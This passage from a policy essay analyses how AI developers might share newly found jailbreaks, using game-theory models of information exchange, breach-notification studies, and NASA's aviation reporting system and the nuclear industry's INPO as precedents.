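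Trust takes time to build, but a law can help, for instance by barring officials from using a report to punish the person who sent it. The time this takes is therefore a better argument for confidentiality and a neutral host than for avoiding legislation.

Together, the premises support starting with voluntary rules for newly discovered attacks that have harmed nobody. They give much less support to letting a company choose when to tell a victim, as OpenAI did in the Medicare incident. The case for a voluntary system also weakens as agencies hire specialists and definitions become settled.

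### Two developers and a repeated exchange

Naghizadeh and Liu model information sharing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would gain if everyone cooperated. In the version with two developers, each gains *b* from the other's report and loses *c* by sharing its own. The gain might come from blocking a jailbreak before criminals use it. The loss includes staff time, reputational damage, help given to a competitor and legal risk.

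Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 4. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. The table shows what each developer gets from one exchange.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −4, B gets 10 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 10, B gets −4 | Both get 0 |

Developer A is better off by 4 if it withholds, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. If they meet only once, both withhold and get nothing.

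Developers that expect to find new attacks every month have more to lose. Suppose they share until one of them cheats, and then the exchange ends for good. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be how much a developer values a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. It is low if the developer is impatient or doubts that the exchange will last.

A developer that keeps sharing earns *b* − *c* in every round, which is worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) in total. A developer that cheats gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when

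(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ *c*/*b*.

With a gain of 10 and a cost of 4, the weight must be at least 0.4. At exactly 0.4, earning 6 in every round is worth 10, the same as cheating once. Legal rules change this threshold by changing the cost of sharing:

| Situation | Cost of sharing | Lowest weight that supports sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 0.4 |
| Sharing exposes the company to lawsuits or penalties | 9 | 0.9 |
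| A safe harbour removes some of the legal risk | 2 | 0.2 |

A company that faces serious legal exposure therefore has an incentive to share only if it cares about the next round almost as much as the present one. This gives some support to the Forum's request for clearer antitrust guidance. It also suggests that the repeated short extensions of the 2015 Information Sharing Act discourage sharing, because a lapse makes sharing legally riskier and doubt about renewal makes companies less sure that the exchange will continue.

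The threshold so far applies when a developer always notices its partner withholding something. If it notices only with probability *q*, the threshold rises to *c*/(*c* + *q*(*b* − *c*)). In the original example, the threshold is about 0.57 if a developer notices half of all withholding and about 0.87 if it notices a tenth.

In Naghizadeh and Liu's fuller model, an observer can also wrongly suspect an honest company. They show that sufficiently patient companies can still come close to full sharing if an independent monitor publishes its assessments, or if the companies can tell each other whom they suspect. A coordination body could act as the monitor for AI developers. For example, it might notice that one member's model already blocks a new jailbreak that works on every other member's, and ask whether that member had known about it.

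### Penalties and private discoveries

A legal duty to share can work even if the parties never deal with each other again. A company that cares only about money will report when the penalty for not reporting, multiplied by the chance of detection, is greater than the cost of sharing. If the cost is 4 and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed 40. If the chance is 80%, as it might be when an attack has taken a hospital's computers offline, the penalty need only exceed 5.

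Existing penalties may be too small for events that are hard to detect. If the chance of detection is 10%, California's maximum fine of $1 million amounts to an expected fine of $100,000.

Laube and Böhme (2016) modelled laws that require companies to report security breaches to an authority. In their model, an auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the company hid it or never knew about it, so a fine large enough to deter companies from hiding breaches may also punish those that were unaware of them. They concluded that it may be difficult to set a penalty at which the law benefits society, even under optimistic assumptions about how useful the reports are.

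A duty to share can also change how hard companies look for problems. In an earlier model, Laube and Böhme (2015) found that companies under mandatory sharing would spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, though some ways of enforcing the duty could shift spending back towards prevention. If an AI developer had to report every jailbreak its red team found, and each report brought legal risk, it could reduce that risk by running a smaller red team. In a voluntary exchange, the company gets useful findings from others in return for what its red team discovers.

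Reporting rules are easier to enforce when people outside the company can see the incident. A victim or a journalist may reveal it, and investigators can then check the company's records to see when it found out. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports once attackers are exploiting a flaw, when someone outside the company may already have seen the attack. China's 2021 rules also cover unexploited flaws, but a company's failure to report one of those is much harder to detect.

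### Larger groups and governments

An exchange with more members is worth more to each of them, but it is also easier to exploit. Suppose an exchange has six developers, the number in the Forum, and each gains 10 units of benefit from every other member that shares and loses 4 by sharing its own findings. If all six share, each has a net gain of 46 per round. If one withholds, it gains 50, while the other five gain 36 each.

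The others could threaten to close the exchange, and that threat, if believed, would keep a company sharing even if it put a weight of only 0.08 on the next round. But five companies are unlikely to each give up 36 a round to punish one free rider. They have more reason to tolerate cheating when members often find the same flaws, because they then lose little when one company withholds its findings. A coordinator that can suspend a single member could make a more believable threat, although suspension would leave that member's users less protected.

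Developers also differ in what they contribute. A company with an excellent red team may supply most of the findings and learn little in return. If it gains 3 from the other company's findings and loses 4 by sharing its own, sharing will not be worthwhile, however much it values future exchanges. Withholding its findings could still do the public serious harm, because neither number includes harm to anyone outside the two companies. This gives governments a reason to fund, protect or require sharing.

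Reports to a government fit the model badly because the government usually shares no attacks in return. The reporting company then gains almost nothing, so it needs another reason to report, either some other benefit or a penalty for silence. The company may also fear that officials will use its report for spying or prosecution, which makes it less willing to share. Independent researchers get no attacks in return either, so they need credit, payment or protection from lawsuits.

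### What studies of companies have found

Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies of stock prices, from 2003 and 2004, in which companies lost market value after announcing ordinary security breaches. They also describe a 2003 model by Gordon and colleagues, which predicts that companies will not keep a sharing agreement without a further incentive, such as making one member pay for another's losses.

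Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more optimistic conclusion with a 2005 model, which assumes that customers may have more confidence in a company that shares security information. If this effect is large enough, one company's decision to share encourages its competitor to do the same. The two models' results differ largely because they assume different customer responses, and AI developers do not yet know how their own customers would respond.

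Legal duties to report breaches have produced surprisingly few reports. *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws* found that less than 0.05% of American companies had notified a breach over eight years, but in a British survey, 88% of companies had experienced data theft in 2009. The figures come from different countries, and the American data were incomplete, so the gap does not measure how much companies concealed. The study also found that enforced sanctions increase compliance and that fear for a company's reputation is a major reason for not complying, as the model would predict.

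There is better evidence that such laws reduce harm. According to Naghizadeh and Liu, a 2011 study by Romanosky and colleagues found that identity theft fell after American states introduced disclosure laws. *Fool Me Twice?* (2019) used breach records from 2005 to 2016 and found that policies that made breaches more expensive reduced a company's later breaches by up to 50%. Some of that fall could be concealment, since heavier penalties also give companies more reason to hide breaches. Both studies concern stolen personal data, which victims may notice themselves, so they provide little evidence about a jailbreak that only its finder has seen.

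### NASA's aviation reporting system

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but the airline discussed it only internally. In May 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme so that such warnings would reach everyone.

The FAA soon recognised that its power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. The agency asked NASA, which had no such power, to receive the reports instead. NASA agreed, partly because it wanted the data for its research on human error, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

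People who report to NASA receive limited immunity. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days will not face a fine or a licence suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, this protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

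NASA staff remove all identifying details from a report, return the part with the pilot's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. NASA may not tell the FAA who was involved, even if asked, and the FAA may not ask. Immunity gives pilots a personal reason to report even if nobody else does, so the system does not depend on pilots getting reports from others in return. Securing that immunity took what AOPA calls a "significant bureaucratic battle".

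NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. Two analysts look at each report within five working days and can send an alert to whoever is able to fix the problem, though NASA cannot order anyone to act on it. By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots might miss in bad weather.

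These numbers show that people use the system, but they are a poor measure of safety. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an encyclopedia entry, warns against using the number of voluntary reports to estimate how often something happens. The increase might partly reflect more flights or easier online forms. Still, two million reports are good evidence that immunity and a neutral host can lead people to report information that an enforcement agency would not otherwise see.

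The immunity protects pilots who report near misses but does not cover accidents, so the FAA keeps its ordinary powers when something visibly goes wrong. The model of penalties and detection supports the same division for AI. Other countries also adopted the idea, at first without a binding treaty on the subject. Britain opened a similar programme in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997, and the International Civil Aviation Organization later included voluntary reporting systems in its standards for member states.

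An AI body could not copy all of aviation's reporting system. NASA can put many reports in a public database once it has removed the names, but a working jailbreak is still dangerous after the names are removed. The report also has to identify the affected model. A pilot mainly fears the FAA, which can promise not to punish, whereas an AI company also fears how its customers and competitors will react. Immunity might work better for individual employees and outside researchers, who mainly worry about losing their jobs, losing their accounts or being sued.

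### INPO and the nuclear operators

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects power stations and sets standards above the legal minimum. INPO says in a report published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that every company licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member since. It has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million a year, roughly 11 times the budget of the American government's centre for testing AI models.

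Members tell INPO about equipment failures and other problems, and it passes the lessons on. They must keep its reports confidential and may not use them to gain a competitive advantage, a rule much like the limits on use in the Forum's agreement. INPO also inspects plants rather than relying on members to volunteer everything, which makes it much harder to hide a problem. The Deepwater Horizon commission described teams of about 20 people, some borrowed from other utilities, who spent two weeks at each site every two years.

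The commission also described how INPO used peer pressure. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and read out a grade for every site, from one (the best) to five. An executive whose site received a four had to explain it on the spot. The grades also affected insurance premiums. Membership was legally voluntary, but the industry's insurer would have considered dropping any company that left INPO.

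INPO took years to gain this authority. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged it during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more power. The turning point came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where inspectors reported serious safety problems from December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly critical letters but was not satisfied with the company's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

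At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, peer pressure through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was not enough until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used its legal power. The two bodies still work together. If INPO learns that a member has broken federal rules, it first lets the company report the violation. If the company does not, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

Emergency shutdowns became much less common over INPO's first 30 years, and the commission gave INPO part of the credit. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* also presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. The NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, so nobody can say how much INPO would have achieved alone.

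The main advantage of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is that its members depend on each other's safety. After Three Mile Island, utilities knew that one bad accident could close everyone's plants. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," one executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). AI developers have less reason to see their fates as linked, because a jailbreak that embarrasses one company may send its customers to another. That could change if the public blamed a disaster on AI in general.

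It is unclear whether INPO can keep its position as new companies enter the nuclear industry. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some others said they might join later, and an adviser to one thought it was too early to commit. Membership was close to universal when the industry consisted of a few dozen established utilities. AI has many more new entrants than nuclear power does.

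INPO also exchanges lessons with foreign operators through the World Association of Nuclear Operators. INPO says increasingly complex American export controls have reduced this sharing in recent years. Even an exchange meant to prevent accidents can therefore face the licensing problems that security researchers had under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### Delay and capture

Critics of voluntary schemes argue that they delay regulation, and the Deepwater Horizon commission gives two examples. When political opposition blocked rules on coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations, the electricity industry adopted a voluntary plan and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. That year, the Securities and Exchange Commission ended a voluntary programme for supervising large investment banks, which its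 chairman called "fundamentally flawed".

Something similar could be happening in nuclear power. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC reduces its oversight because INPO works well, INPO loses some of the regulatory backing that made it effective.

Defenders of voluntary sharing can reply that the law they are accused of delaying might never have passed. Congress did not make cryptography review compulsory or extend the recombinant DNA rules to private companies, and without voluntary action there would have been even less oversight. An exchange of jailbreaks also does not have to replace supervision, as the coal and banking schemes did. A government can protect the exchange and still require companies to report incidents that hurt people. The objection is much stronger if companies cite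 the exchange as an argument against such a law. Legislators could guard against this by setting a date to review the arrangement.

The other common objection is that members will run a voluntary body for their own benefit. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for the oil industry and was also its main lobbyist. Industry representatives told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The institute had also resisted a requirement for full safety management systems. The US government introduced that requirement only after the 2010 spill, almost two decades after Britain did.

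INPO shows that an industry can reduce this danger without giving up control. It does not lobby or promote nuclear power, and it has an advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry. It also pays salaries comparable to those at the companies it inspects, so it can hire people able to challenge them. But most of its board members are chief executives of member companies, and the public cannot read its inspection reports. INPO's independence has depended heavily on the NRC, which inspects the same plants and can close them. An AI body run by developers would need a comparable outside check.
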